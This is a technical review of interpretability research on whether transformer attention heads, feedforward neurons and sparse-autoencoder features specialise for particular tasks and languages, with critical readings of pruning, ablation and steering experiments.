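Training could single out coordinates even though the architecture doesn't. Adam, the standard optimiser for transformers, adjusts the step size of each weight separately, using that weight's squared gradients. These squares depend on the choice of axes, so Adam's updates do too. Singh (2026), in *The Loss Does Not See the Basis, but Adam Does*, trained copies of a transformer that initially computed the same function and differed only by a rotation of the query and key coordinates inside each head. Under plain gradient descent the copies remained indistinguishable. Under Adam they diverged at the first step, and by the end of training the products of their query and key matrices differed by 56%. The same argument applies to the value and output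 matrices. The experiment shows that Adam's result depends on the coordinates, but not that Adam aligns them with tasks.

The residual stream also has no privileged basis, yet it develops the outlier coordinates that complicated the search for a language network. *From Attention to Activation* (2024) traced these outliers to Adam and removed them with a version of the optimiser that does its calculations on rotated axes. *S2D* (2026) cites further evidence that the outliers disappear without any loss of performance when the basis is rotated. An optimiser alone can therefore make single coordinates special. But the outliers hardly vary with the input, so they are a poor model for a neuron that serves a particular task.

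The activations of attention neurons offer a weak hint of structure. Pochinkov and colleagues found that most centre on zero, but a minority have two peaks or centre on another value. A random mixture of many independent features should have a single, bell-shaped peak, so two peaks could mean that a coordinate tracks something in particular. But many heads attend to the first token when their usual function doesn't apply, which gives them nearly the same $z_i$ each time. Switching between this inactive state and an active one could also produce two peaks in many of a head's coordinates, in any basis.

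### Pruning attention neurons and whole heads

If attention coordinates are arbitrary, pruning them should separate two abilities less cleanly than pruning feedforward neurons does. Pochinkov and Schoots made this comparison when they removed coding ability. The table sets their results for attention neurons beside the feedforward gaps given earlier (accuracy lost on code minus accuracy lost on general text, in percentage points):

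| Model | Trained with dropout | Feedforward neurons | Attention neurons |
|---|---|---|---|
| OPT-1.3B | Yes | 59.6 | 28.4 |
| Galactica-1.3B | Yes | 52.4 | 41.7 |
| RoBERTa-355M | Yes | 58.3 | 41.5 |
| Pythia-1.4B | No | 46.2 | 46.6 |

Three of the models fit the prediction, but Pythia doesn't. Pochinkov and Schoots suggest that dropout, which switches off random units during training, makes feedforward neurons more specialised. That would explain why Pythia, which was trained without dropout, has the lowest figure for feedforward neurons, but not why it has the highest for attention neurons. Because it is the only model trained without dropout, the difference could also come from its data or another feature of its training.

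Even a gap of 46.6 points doesn't show that single attention neurons have a meaning. In any basis, some of a head's coordinates will happen to align more closely with what the head does on code, and pruning by a ratio score will select them. A better test is to change the basis and prune again. Pochinkov and Schoots did this with singular value decomposition, which rewrites the product of the output and value matrices in a new orthogonal basis. Accuracy before pruning hardly changed, as expected from the algebra. Pruning in the new basis was no more selective than in the original one, and possibly slightly less.

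They had hoped that the new axes would separate abilities better. The result also suggests that the original coordinates weren't special, because replacing them should have made pruning clearly worse if training had aligned them with particular skills. However, the new axes aren't random and may reflect some structure of their own, so a random rotation would be a cleaner control.

Pruning whole heads worked worst, even though heads are the same in every basis. The gap in top-ten accuracy, excluding the most common tokens, was 15 to 19 points for heads, 35 to 38 for attention neurons and 39 to 66 for feedforward neurons. A head's score was the mean or median of its neurons' scores, so a head with a small part devoted to code would have received an ordinary score. Activity may also be a poor guide to what a head does, since that depends largely on where it attends. In the reverse experiment,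 which removed general ability and kept code, some methods of choosing what to prune in attention did worse than random choice.

### Heads for kinds of answer

Scores based on the model's answer give clearer evidence. Yu and Ananiadou studied six kinds of answer in GPT2-large and Llama-7B: languages, capitals, countries, colours, numbers and months. They scored each head by how much its output directly raised the log probability of the right word, then zeroed the top 1% (7 heads in GPT2-large and 10 in Llama-7B). The probability of the right answer fell by 53% in GPT2-large and 48% in Llama-7B, compared with about 9% in both models for unrelated kinds of answer. Languages, capitals and countries shared many top heads, while colours relied on different ones.

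They also scored single neurons. One attention neuron in Llama-7B has an output vector that promotes "German", "Greek", "Netherlands" and "Dutch". This meaning may belong to the head rather than the neuron, because if a head's output mostly concerns countries, its output vectors will tend to promote country words in any basis. The example therefore may not contradict the claim that attention coordinates are arbitrary.

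The top neurons were also much less consistent across sentences than the heads. Zeroing each sentence's top 200 attention neurons and top 100 feedforward neurons reduced the probability of the right answer by more than 99%, compared with 0.14% for random neurons. But in Llama-7B, only 13 neurons ranked in the top 300 for more than half of the sentences about languages, compared with 95 for months. The average over the six kinds of answer was 14% of the 300 in Llama-7B and 28% in GPT2-large.

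These scores credit a head for promoting a word, so they tie heads to what the model is about to write. *Head Pursuit* (2025) similarly looks for the heads that most influence a model's ability to write about a domain such as colours or numbers. Reversing the sign of those heads' outputs impaired the targeted task. *Focusing on Language* (2025) found heads that matter for writing in a particular language. A head that promotes country names could be useful in a geography quiz, a translation and a football report, so its speciality doesn't correspond to a single task.

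### Recall and reasoning

In *Disentangling Recall and Reasoning in Transformer Models*, Fartale, Kattamuri and colleagues (2025) compared two broader abilities in Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. They used 30 prompts that required recalling a fact, such as "What is the capital of France?", and 30 that required reasoning, including puzzles about working out the grammar of an unfamiliar language from translated sentences. They tested whether each attention head and feedforward neuron behaved differently at the last token between the two sets.

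They counted 583 heads as consistently specialised, about 74% of the total: 239 for recall, 219 for reasoning and 125 "mixed". About a third of the feedforward neurons also passed a strict test for a difference. Fartale and colleagues then disabled the layers, heads and neurons they had linked to each ability, with these changes in accuracy:

| Disabled | Recall | Reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| Recall parts | −15% | −2% |
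| Reasoning parts | −3% | −14% |
| Random parts | −2% | −2% |

This is a double dissociation, but a fragile one. If the tests used the same 30 prompts per ability, a drop of 15% is four or five questions. The high counts of specialised parts are also weaker evidence of specialisation than they seem. A grammar puzzle is much longer than a question about a capital city and contains words from an unfamiliar language, so most heads would probably behave differently on it even if none were involved in reasoning.

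The results don't support the paper's broader claims either. Its abstract describes the same pattern in the Qwen, LLaMA and Mistral families, but the experiments use only the one Qwen model, and the conclusion lists the other families as future work. The paper also places recall in early and middle layers and reasoning in deep ones. But in its cross-validation, the layers that consistently favoured reasoning were 1, 2 and 18 of 28, while layers 19 and 25 favoured recall.

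### Five heads for mathematics

The best evidence that some attention heads are tied to particular tasks comes from *Compressed Sensing for Capability Localization in Large Language Models* (Bair, Xu and colleagues, 2026). They studied mathematics, coding, swearing and rhyming in Llama and Qwen models with 1 to 14 billion parameters. Zeroing as few as five heads reduced performance on the targeted ability by up to 60% and left performance on unrelated benchmarks largely unchanged.

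Testing every head separately would take one evaluation per head, so they switched off random groups of heads and worked out the effect of each head from the results:

$$y = \Phi x + \varepsilon$$

Each row of $\Phi$ records which heads were off in one run, $y$ holds the accuracy in each run, and $x$ holds the unknown effect of each head. Lasso regression then estimates $x$, setting most of the effects to zero. This needs up to 50 times fewer evaluations than testing heads one by one. The method assumes that few heads matter and that their effects roughly add up, so it may misjudge heads that can replace each other.

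Ablation also avoids a problem with ranking heads by the gradients of their weights. In *Same Function, Different Gradients*, Kim (2026) multiplied a head's query matrix by a constant and divided its key matrix by the same constant, which changes the gradients but not the model's predictions. Using different constants for different heads also changes the ranking. In 66 tests on language classifiers, the median overlap between the top three heads before and after rescaling was one-third. In the most extreme of 14 pruning tests, rankings from two functionally identical models led to pruned versions with 50.9% and 94.8% accuracy on movie reviews.

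Bair and colleagues found their mathematics heads using 100 problems from GSM8K, a dataset of word problems that need worked solutions. The same heads also mattered for a separate arithmetic dataset with short sums, so they aren't specific to GSM8K's format or to writing long answers. But they can't do mathematics alone, since performance was poor when Bair and colleagues kept only the task-specific heads and removed most of the others. The team also found "universal heads", whose removal harms many abilities at once.

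Li and Subramani seem to have found the opposite, since ablating one task's circuit hurt other tasks about as much as it hurt that task. But their circuits contained 10% of all components, including many whole feedforward blocks, while Bair and colleagues removed only a handful of heads. Both results make sense if a few strong contributors are specialised and most of the others are general, as Han and colleagues found among feedforward neurons.

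For a range of tasks and models, *Can Capability Enhancement be Localized?* (2026) found small sets of attention heads whose removal improves performance without further training. A head can therefore affect one task more than others by interfering with it rather than by helping to perform it.

### Heads that copy

Many heads perform an operation that isn't specific to any subject. The best-known example is the induction head, which continues a repeated pattern. In a text that contains "Mrs Dursley" and later "Mrs" again, a head in an earlier layer adds information about the preceding word to the position of "Dursley". At the second "Mrs", the induction head uses this information to attend to "Dursley" and raise its probability as the next word. The same mechanism works for a variable name in a program or a term in a contract.

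Merullo, Eickhoff and Pavlick (2023), in *Circuit Component Reuse Across Tasks in Transformer Language Models*, tested whether larger groups of heads are reused as well. They compared two tasks in GPT-2 Medium. One is the recipient task: if Matthew and Robert are together and Robert then gives someone a ring, the model should name Matthew. The other is naming the colour of one of three objects, such as a blue pencil, a black necklace and a yellow lighter. They traced each circuit backwards from the output by replacing the outputs of heads with their values on an altered prompt:

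1. In both tasks, some heads detect a repeated word ("Robert" or "pencil").
2. In the recipient task, "inhibition" heads use this to steer later heads away from "Robert". In the colour task, "content gatherer" heads collect information about which object the question concerns.
3. In both tasks, "mover" heads attend to one of the candidate words and copy it to the output.

The circuits had 25 of their 32 heads in common, or 78%. The recipient task had three inhibition heads and a "negative mover" head, which lowers the probability of whatever it attends to, while the colour task instead had three content gatherers. But Merullo and colleagues note that in GPT-2 Small, the recipient circuit shares essentially no heads with the circuit another team had found for comparing numbers. The recipient and colour tasks overlap because both require choosing a word from the prompt and copying it.

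Merullo and colleagues then used this similarity to fix the model's mistakes. GPT-2 Medium always answered the colour questions with one of the three colours, but was right only 49.6% of the time. The inhibition heads were active but spread their attention over all the colours. When the researchers forced these heads and the negative mover head to attend to the two wrong colours, accuracy rose to 93.7% with no new mistakes. Some improvement was to be expected, because the researchers supplied the information about which colours were wrong. Changing the negative mover head alone raised accuracy to 78.1%. More interestingly, changing the inhibition heads made the mover heads attend less to the wrong colours, as it would in the recipient task.

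The experiment covered only heads and let the feedforward blocks recompute their outputs. Two tasks could therefore share most of their heads and still use different feedforward neurons, for example to recognise names and colours. One case of reuse also doesn't show how common reuse is. *Causal Localization of Evidence Effects in Transformers* (2026) warns against assuming either reuse or its absence in a new setting. It found that heads selected on symbolic prompts also had some effect on the same kind of problem in ordinary English. But both versions required a yes-or-no answer, so the heads may have been producing that answer rather than evaluating the evidence.

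### From heads to feedforward neurons

If heads fetch information and feedforward neurons act on it, the parts of a model that a task uses may be easier to find by looking at both together. *From Heads to Neurons* (Wang, Hu and Jiang, 2026) tried this on four tasks in two models that process images and text, LLaVA-1.5-7B and Qwen2.5-VL-7B. The tasks were answering questions about an image, reading text in it, captioning it, and matching images with text. All four used the same 12,000 images, so differences between the tasks couldn't come from the images.

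They began by replacing each head's output with the average output of the other heads in its layer, and kept the 25 to 30 heads whose replacement hurt the task most. Next, they measured each feedforward neuron's direct contribution to the right answer, $c_k = h_k\,(u_k \cdot e_y)$, where $u_k$ is the neuron's output vector and $e_y$ is the direction that raises the score of answer $y$. A neuron's importance is how much this contribution falls when they disable each important head $a$:

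$$I_k = \sum_a w_a\, \mathbb{E}\big[\max(0,\; c_k - c_k^{(-a)})\big]$$

The weights $w_a$ are larger for heads that matter more to the task. If a neuron normally adds 0.6 to the answer's score but only 0.2 when a head is disabled, the neuron gets 0.4 for that head.

The table shows how much performance fell, relative to the intact model and averaged over the four tasks, when they masked 1% of the feedforward neurons:

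| How the neurons were chosen | LLaVA | Qwen |
|---|---|---|
| Contribution that depends on the task's heads | 18.4% | 21.9% |
| Contribution that depends on random heads | 6.9% | 11.6% |
| Contribution alone | 5.3% | 8.2% |
| At random | 1.2% | 2.0% |

Neurons that rely on a task's important heads evidently matter much more to the task than neurons that only push towards the right answer. Asking whether a capability resides in heads or in neurons is therefore less useful, since the neurons' effect depends on the heads' output.

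However, many of the selected neurons served more than one task. Masking a group of neurons that a task shared with others usually hurt performance more than masking the neurons specific to that task. Neurons shared with question answering had especially large effects. For captioning, masking a group that involved neurons for reading text did the most damage, probably because many of the pictures contained writing. After the researchers removed the writing, masking the neurons shared by captioning and question answering did the most damage.

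The comparison is biased towards shared neurons because it compares the most damaging of several shared groups with a single task-specific group. The groups may also differ in size. Masking the same number of neurons in every group would show whether a shared neuron matters more than a task-specific one.

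## What has the search for language-specific neurons shown?

Human languages are convenient for testing the hypothesis because a text is usually in one language, so researchers can label it without deciding which abilities it requires, and translations provide the same content in many languages. A "French neuron" can mean one that is more active on French than on other languages (preference), one that affects whether the model writes French when it is changed (steering), or one whose removal makes the model worse at French (need). The evidence is strong for preference and, in languages the model handles well, for steering. It is weaker for need, because disabling the best-chosen neurons lowers scores mainly in the target language but leaves most of the model's ability in that language intact.

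### An entropy score for languages

Tang, Luo and colleagues (2024), in *Language-Specific Neurons*, introduced the score that most later studies use or criticise. It works as follows:

1. Run text in each language $l$ through the model and record $p_k^l$, the share of tokens on which neuron $k$ is active. In gated models, "active" means that the gate, $\mathrm{SiLU}(g_k \cdot x)$, is positive.
2. Divide by the total over all languages, so that the shares add up to one: $q_k^l = p_k^l / \sum_{l'} p_k^{l'}$.
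3. Compute the entropy, which is low when one or two languages account for most of the activity:

$$H_k = -\sum_l q_k^l \ln q_k^l$$

4. Keep the 1% of neurons with the lowest entropy. Assign each one to every language in which $p_k^l$ exceeds a threshold, which was 51.5% of tokens in LLaMA-2 70B.

Here is an example with invented numbers for three languages:

| | Active on Chinese | Active on English | Active on French | Entropy |
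|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neuron A | 60% | 3% | 3% | 0.37 |
| Neuron B | 60% | 60% | 60% | 1.10 |
| Neuron C | 0.6% | 0.03% | 0.03% | 0.37 |

Neuron A's shares are 0.91, 0.045 and 0.045, which contribute 0.087, 0.141 and 0.141 to the entropy. Neuron B has the highest entropy possible with three languages. Neuron C has the same entropy as A but is hardly ever active, so the threshold in the last step excludes it.

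Whether a neuron counts as language-specific depends on which languages are compared. A neuron active on both Hindi and Urdu will look specific to Hindi if the comparison leaves out Urdu. *How Programming Concepts and Neurons Are Shared in Code Language Models* (2025), which applies the score to programming languages, notes that the result also depends heavily on the thresholds.

Tang and colleagues set the selected neurons in LLaMA-2 70B to zero, one language at a time, and had GPT-4 grade the model's answers to general questions from 1 to 10:

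| Language of the question | Intact | Random neurons off | Its own neurons off | Most harmful other language's neurons off |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chinese | 4.30 | 4.18 | 2.46 | 3.21 (Japanese) |
| French | 4.19 | 4.22 | 2.50 | 2.57 (Spanish) |
| Spanish | 3.51 | 3.35 | 2.01 | 2.29 (French) |
| Vietnamese | 3.70 | 3.53 | 2.74 | 3.01 (French) |
| Indonesian | 4.16 | 4.42 | 2.84 | 3.34 (Spanish) |
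| Japanese | 2.86 | 2.99 | 1.84 | 2.31 (Chinese) |

The model's performance in each language fell most when that language's own neurons were turned off, though turning off the Spanish neurons hurt French almost as much. Tang and colleagues concluded that a model's proficiency in a language comes mainly from this small subset of neurons. However, they measured only how well the model wrote or predicted text in the language. In one example, they turned off the Chinese neurons and asked the model in simplified Chinese to describe reaching the summit of Everest. It replied as a climber on the summit, but in a mix of traditional characters and English. Turning off the neurons had apparently disrupted the language of the answer but not the model's comprehension of the question.

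### Language or script?

Verma, Chatterjee and colleagues (2026), in *Multilingual Language Models Encode Script Over Linguistic Structure*, tested what these neurons respond to by rewriting Hindi, Chinese and other languages in Latin letters. If the neurons responded to the language itself, the entropy score should have selected the same ones for both versions. In Llama-3.2-1B, the two sets typically had a Jaccard overlap below 0.3, and almost none of the neurons selected for the rewritten text were also selected for English. Shuffling the words in each sentence made less difference, and the overlap with the original set was often above 0.7 in languages with distinctive scripts, such as Thai and Korean.

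Many "Hindi neurons" are therefore better described as neurons for Hindi in its usual script. Larger models, with 8 and 9 billion parameters, used mostly different neurons for the rewritten text even though they translated it fairly well, so the difference isn't due to an inability to read it.

Chinese and Japanese, which share many characters, fit this explanation. *Distribution-aware Language Neuron Identification in Multilingual Large Language Models* (2026) found that in Llama-3.1-8B, 93% of the neurons that responded distinctively to Chinese responded the same way to at least one other language, most often Japanese alone. Its method compares the full range of a neuron's gate values across languages. The entropy score depends only on whether the gate is positive, so it misses a neuron whose gate is positive in every language but much larger in one, or negative in only one.

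The entropy score can't find neurons whose average gate value is negative, and this matters most for English. Tang and colleagues found only 836 English neurons in LLaMA-2 70B, compared with roughly 5,000 to 6,000 for each of the other languages, and suggested that a model's dominant language needs fewer neurons of its own. But in the newer study, 63% to 72% of the English neurons had a negative average gate value on English text. Changing the English neurons that the new method selected clearly made the model worse at predicting English, while changing those selected by two entropy-based scores had no measurable effect. The entropy score therefore at least partly explains why so few English neurons were found.

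*LangFIR* (2026) used sparse autoencoder features instead of neurons and removed two features per language from Llama 3.1 8B. Removing a language's features made the model worse at predicting that language and hardly affected the others, but removing the English features did almost nothing. One possible explanation in the paper is that information about English is mixed up with general concepts.

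### Steering the output language

LLaMA-2 often answers in the wrong language when the question isn't in English. When Tang and colleagues raised the neurons for the question's language to their usual level, the share of answers in the right language rose from 40% to 99% for Indonesian and from 60% to 97% for Vietnamese. The graded quality of the answers changed much less, by between −0.13 and +0.51 points.

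Forcing a model to answer in a different language from the question is harder. In *Language Arithmetics*, Gurgurov, Trinley and colleagues (2025) tried this with six simple questions in 21 languages. They switched off the neurons for the question's language and added the target language's average activations to the target language's neurons. Llama-3.1-8B then answered in the target language 55% of the time, or 43% if they left the neurons for the question's language on. The method worked better for languages common in training data, such as German and Japanese. When they switched off the English neurons and then those of other major languages, the model increasingly fell back on languages such as Russian, Arabic and Chinese, although it still gave some answers in English.

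Some of a language's neurons can be better at switching a model's output into that language, and others at switching it out. *Distribution-aware Language Neuron Identification in Multilingual Large Language Models* divided its English neurons by the sign of their average gate value on English text. Changing the 68 positive neurons, together with the other language's neurons, switched output into English 96% of the time and out of English 15% of the time. Changing the 68 top-ranked negative neurons instead switched output into English 43% of the time and out of English 76% of the time.

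Steering shows that these neurons influence which language the model writes, but not that they contain the model's knowledge of that language. A neuron could act as a switch between two languages while the vocabulary and grammar of both depended on other neurons. When Verma and colleagues gave Hindi neurons their average English values, the model switched to fluent English and perplexity fell to 31% of its original level. A drop in perplexity, which normally means better predictions, can therefore reflect a change of language instead.

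### Does competence depend on these neurons?

Mondal, Sen and colleagues (2025), in *Language-specific Neurons Do Not Facilitate Cross-Lingual Transfer*, tried to improve models' task performance using language neurons. They trained Llama 3.1 8B and Mistral Nemo 12B in English on two tasks: deciding whether one sentence follows from another, and finding the answer to a question in a passage. They then tested the models in languages including Vietnamese, Hindi and Urdu, while setting the tested language's neurons to a high, average, low or zero value. None of these settings helped consistently. In Llama, for example, setting the neurons chosen by the entropy score to their average values changed accuracy on the sentence task by −1.0 to +0.4 points. Training the language neurons didn't help either, and gave results similar to training random neurons.

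The paper also reports that zeroing the neurons made text prediction much worse without a matching loss on the tasks. Its figures support this for the sentence task, where zeroing the neurons chosen by the entropy score lowered scores by at most 1.5 points. But on question answering, the same intervention lowered scores by 4 to 30 points in every language and model tested. Question answering requires copying out a phrase in the target language, while the sentence task only requires choosing a label, so the neurons may matter more for writing a language than for understanding it. However, the comparison doesn't include zeroing random neurons, so some of the loss could be general disruption.

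Le and Li (2026), in *CRANE*, did include random neurons when they tested need directly in LLaMA2-7B. Their own method traces the model's output back through the network to estimate each neuron's contribution. It then selects neurons whose contributions are unusually concentrated in a few large values when the text is in the target language. They zeroed the same number of neurons under each method and measured accuracy on four-option tests, where guessing gives 25%:

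| Neurons zeroed | English exams | Chinese exams | Vietnamese reading |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 45.8% | 34.7% | 37.2% |
| English, entropy score | 45.8% | 33.5% | 37.1% |
| Chinese, entropy score | 45.9% | 34.1% | 37.8% |
| Vietnamese, entropy score | 45.5% | 33.8% | 38.3% |
| English, CRANE | 34.8% | 28.0% | 28.1% |
| Chinese, CRANE | 43.7% | 33.1% | 33.4% |
| Vietnamese, CRANE | 35.2% | 28.2% | 22.3% |
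| Random (three sets) | 42.5–44.9% | 31.7–32.7% | 36.0–36.8% |

Zeroing the neurons chosen by the entropy score did less harm than zeroing random ones, so a neuron can strongly prefer a language without being necessary for understanding it. The neurons chosen by CRANE matter much more, but they aren't clearly tied to one language. Zeroing the Vietnamese set hurt the English exams nearly as much as zeroing the English set did, and zeroing the Chinese set hurt the Chinese exams less than zeroing random neurons did. Le and Li call the neurons language-selective but non-exclusive. The Vietnamese set fits that description best, because without it the model did no better than guessing in Vietnamese. Each language had a different test, so some of the differences between languages may come from the tests.

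*Distribution-aware Language Neuron Identification in Multilingual Large Language Models* avoids this problem by using the same questions in every language. The researchers gave each language's neurons their average value in the other languages and recorded the loss of accuracy in Llama-3.1-8B:

| Method of selection | Reading, target language | Reading, other languages | Maths, target language | Maths, other languages |
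|---|---|---|---|---|
| Entropy score | 2.8 points | 0.1 | 7.0 points | 0.9 |
| Full range of gate values | 4.9 points | 0.0 | 9.4 points | 0.2 |

This is the best evidence that these neurons are needed for the target language, because the damage is almost entirely confined to it. The damage is also limited, since the larger loss in reading removed only 22% of the model's advantage over guessing (27% in SmolLM3, a smaller model). Part of it may come from the replacement values, which could make the model process the text as if it were in another language. It does not come merely from moving neurons far from their normal values, because a control that moved random neurons in the same layers equally far had only about 1% of the effect on text prediction.

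Most of what a model needs for a language seems to be shared with other languages. *Computational Lesions in Multilingual Language Models Separate Shared and Language-specific Brain Alignment* (2026) zeroed weights instead of neurons. Zeroing the weights important for all three languages it tested raised perplexity by several orders of magnitude, while zeroing those specific to one language did more selective damage.

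### Can training these neurons improve a language?

The negative result on training may depend on the training data. Mondal and colleagues trained even the Vietnamese neurons only on English examples of the tasks. In *Sparse Subnetwork Enhancement for Underrepresented Languages in Large Language Models* (2025), Gurgurov, Bäumel and colleagues used up to 100 million tokens of text in each of 12 target languages, including Maltese, Welsh and Nepali. They trained only the weights of the neurons selected by the entropy score, which made up less than 1% of the model. On average, this improved performance in the target languages more than training the whole model or an equal number of random neurons did, and the model kept its general ability.

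Training neurons can add knowledge of a language even if the model didn't depend on them before, so a larger gain from training the selected neurons isn't evidence that the model needed them. It may not even show that the particular neurons matter, because the random neurons came evenly from all layers, while most of the selected ones were in the upper layers. Training random neurons from the same layers as the selected ones would be a better comparison.

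### Neurons that move text between languages

A different approach is to look for what such neurons do. Several studies suggest that a multilingual model converts its input into a shared, largely English-like representation in the early layers, processes the meaning there, and converts the result back at the end. Tezuka and Inoue (2025), in *The Transfer Neurons Hypothesis*, looked for the feedforward neurons responsible for each conversion. They located the shared space by averaging the model's internal states for sentences in English and their translations, and each language's own space by averaging its states alone. If $C$ is one of these averages in layer $i$, a neuron's score is how much closer its output moves the residual stream to $C$, averaged over many sentences:

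$$\mathrm{Score}_k = \mathbb{E}\big[\cos(s + h_k u_k,\, C) - \cos(s,\, C)\big], \qquad s = r^{(i-1)} + a^{(i)}$$

Tezuka and Inoue zeroed the 1,000 early neurons in LLaMA3-8B that moved text most strongly towards the shared space. This made the model's states for a sentence and its translation hardly more alike than its states for two unrelated sentences. They then tested factual questions that the intact model could answer fairly well. Scores, out of 1, fell by 0.49 in Italian and 0.41 in Dutch, but by only 0.15 in Japanese and 0.06 in Korean. Zeroing random neurons lowered scores by at most 0.04.

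The model depends on these early neurons, but most of them aren't specific to one language. The Dutch and Italian sets had an overlap of 0.75, and for every language except Japanese, the neurons' activity was almost unrelated to whether the text was in that language. The late neurons, which move text out of the shared space, were more language-specific, which fits the evidence that language neurons mainly affect output.

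The pattern of damage doesn't fit the hypothesis well, however. Japanese and Korean start furthest from the shared space, so performance in those languages should drop most when text can't reach it, but it dropped least. The Dutch and Italian sets of neurons might include some that matter for answering questions in any language. Zeroing these sets while the model answers English questions would show whether the loss has anything to do with moving between languages.

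### How far does this carry over to arithmetic?

The warning about preference also applies to arithmetic, since neurons that are especially active on sums may contribute little to the answers. Verma and colleagues' experiment with scripts could be adapted by writing the same sum in digits and in words. Neurons that matter only for the version in digits may be involved in reading or writing digits rather than in adding.

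Abilities are harder to separate than languages. A passage in Spanish rarely requires Chinese, but a GSM8K-style word problem in Spanish requires reading Spanish as well as doing arithmetic. In the maths results above, changing a language's own neurons lowered the model's score by 9.4 points on maths problems in that language. Someone who tested only Spanish problems could therefore have mistaken Spanish neurons for maths neurons, but the results in other languages show that this would be wrong.

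*Decodable But Not Detachable* tested three models on English maths word problems after zeroing neurons that were much more active on Python code than on English, Spanish or Chinese text. Accuracy fell by 16 to 24 points more than when random neurons were zeroed. In two of the models, zeroing the English neurons had little effect on accuracy. The code neurons might contribute to calculation, or they might process digits and operators, which are common in both code and maths but rarer in the comparison texts. Testing the same neurons on sums written in words, and on code that involves no numbers, would help distinguish these explanations.

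## Is the single neuron the right unit to look at?

Some of the code neurons that matter for word problems might do several unrelated things, in which case "what is this neuron for?" has no good answer. Many researchers have therefore stopped analysing neurons and look at learned features instead. Recent work has revived the case for feedforward neurons. (Attention neurons remain doubtful, since a change of basis can rewrite them without changing the model.)

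### Three features in two neurons

Suppose a network has to register whether a text contains code, a recipe or a contract, but has only two neurons for the job. If the three features are equally important and equally rare, the best arrangement according to Elhage and colleagues is an equilateral triangle:

$$w_{code} = (1,\ 0) \qquad w_{recipe} = (-0.5,\ 0.87) \qquad w_{contract} = (-0.5,\ -0.87)$$

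The network reads a feature by taking the dot product of the two activations with that feature's direction and replacing a negative result with zero. The directions are 120 degrees apart, so each active feature adds −0.5 to the readings of the other two.

| Text contains | Neuron 1 | Neuron 2 | Code reading | Recipe reading | Contract reading |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Code | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
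| A recipe | −0.5 | 0.87 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| A contract | −0.5 | −0.87 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Code and a recipe | 0.5 | 0.87 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 |
| All three | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

When only one feature is present, the interference does no harm. When two are present, each registers at half strength, and when all three are present, they cancel out. If each feature independently appears in 5% of texts, two or more appear together in only 0.7% of them, so the arrangement works well. If each appears in half of the texts, that figure rises to 50%.

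Zeroing neuron 1 in the toy network removes code but leaves recipes and contracts at 0.75, so it looks like a code neuron with mild side effects. Zeroing neuron 2 leaves code intact but makes recipes and contracts indistinguishable. Neither result shows that the network stores three separate features. Pruning experiments on real models also find this kind of partial selectivity, though superposition is only one possible reason for it. Unlike the toy network, a real feedforward layer has a privileged basis, which makes features somewhat more likely to line up with single neurons.

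Which features share neurons may depend on which ones occur together. In other toy networks, Elhage and colleagues found that features that always appeared together tended to be represented at right angles to each other, while features that never did tended to be represented in opposite directions. If large models do the same, the unrelated features that share a neuron will mostly come from different tasks, since those features rarely occur together. A study of one task would then make its neurons look more specialized than they are.

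### Polysemantic neurons in practice

*Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey, counts a neuron as polysemantic only if it responds to multiple concepts and changing it affects behaviour connected with at least two of them. Such neurons are widespread in the studies it reviews. Some neurons that Arora and colleagues examined in Llama 3.1 8B are likely candidates. One neuron in layer 30 has a positive activation on the English pronoun "it" and a negative activation on various Russian nouns and pronouns. Another has a positive activation at the end of phrases such as "Chen and Sandino" and a negative activation on plural forms in German and Ukrainian. Because a gated neuron's activation can have either sign, Arora and colleagues describe each sign separately, which treats one neuron as two units.

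Other neurons are harder to judge, because a neuron can look polysemantic when nobody has found the right description of it. For example, one neuron in layer 24 contributes to sums whose tens digit is 6, and its automatically generated description mentions the US president Lyndon B. Johnson. Johnson was president in the 1960s, so the neuron may just respond to numbers in the sixties.

### Features in place of neurons

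Sparse autoencoders, which Li and Subramani used to compare features with neurons, compute the features $z$ from a model's activations $h$ and then try to rebuild $h$ from them:

$$z = \mathrm{ReLU}(W_{enc}h + b_{enc}) \qquad \hat h = W_{dec}\,z + b_{dec}$$

$$\mathcal{L} = \|h - \hat h\|^2 + \lambda \sum_i |z_i|$$

The vector $z$ has more entries than $h$, commonly four to eight times as many. The first term of the loss penalizes errors in the copy of $h$, and the second pushes most entries of $z$ to zero. Each column of $W_{dec}$ is the direction of one feature, and $z_i$ is how active that feature is. The columns usually have a fixed length, because training could otherwise reduce the second term by shrinking $z$ and lengthening the columns. In the triangle example, an ideal autoencoder with three features would recover the three directions, and code would have its own unit.

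A transcoder is similar, but it reads the input of a feedforward block and predicts the block's output:

$$h_{out} \approx W_{out}\,z + b_{out} \qquad z = \sigma(W_{in}h_{in} + b_{in})$$

A transcoder has the same formula as a plain feedforward block. It is in effect a wider, sparser substitute for the original block, and its features are the substitute's neurons. It imitates how the block turns input into output, while an autoencoder trained on the output describes only that output. *Sparse Transformer* (2026) compared the two in a model whose feedforward output is, by construction, a sum of a few known vectors. The transcoder's final error was 3.8 times lower than the autoencoder's, and its vectors were 53% closer to the true ones, measured by cosine similarity.

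Finding interpretable features in a model doesn't prove that it uses superposition. *Understanding AI from the Inside* notes that the methods used to find these features can find them even where there is no superposition.

### What the features cost

The copy $\hat h$ is never exact, and what it leaves out, the reconstruction error, may matter to the task. When Arora and colleagues built circuits from autoencoder features, they followed the usual practice of including this error as a unit if its score was high enough. A circuit described as made of interpretable features can therefore include a part that nobody has interpreted.

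The features also depend on the size of the dictionary, which is the full set of learned directions. A feature in a small dictionary may split into several in a larger one. Splitting a feature for "bank" is an improvement if it produces separate features for investment banks and river banks, but it might only produce several features that detect the bare word. *A is for Absorption* (2024) measured splitting with probes that predict a word's first letter from a limited number of features. For the letter L, two features did much better than one, so the "starts with L" feature had split, while for N the second feature hardly helped.

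Absorption is a subtler problem. A "starts with S" feature may not activate on "short" because a more specific feature for that word already includes part of its direction. *A is for Absorption* found this more often in wider and sparser autoencoders. In a study of tasks, a feature can therefore drop out of the circuit on some examples even though the model still represents the same information, which would make the circuit look less consistent than it is.

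According to *Understanding AI from the Inside*, two autoencoders trained on the same data from different random starts often share fewer than half of their features. Two teams studying the same model could therefore report different "coding features", whereas the neurons would be the same for both. The gain in separating tasks has also been small so far, since features in Gemma 2 2B were about as task-specific as neurons.

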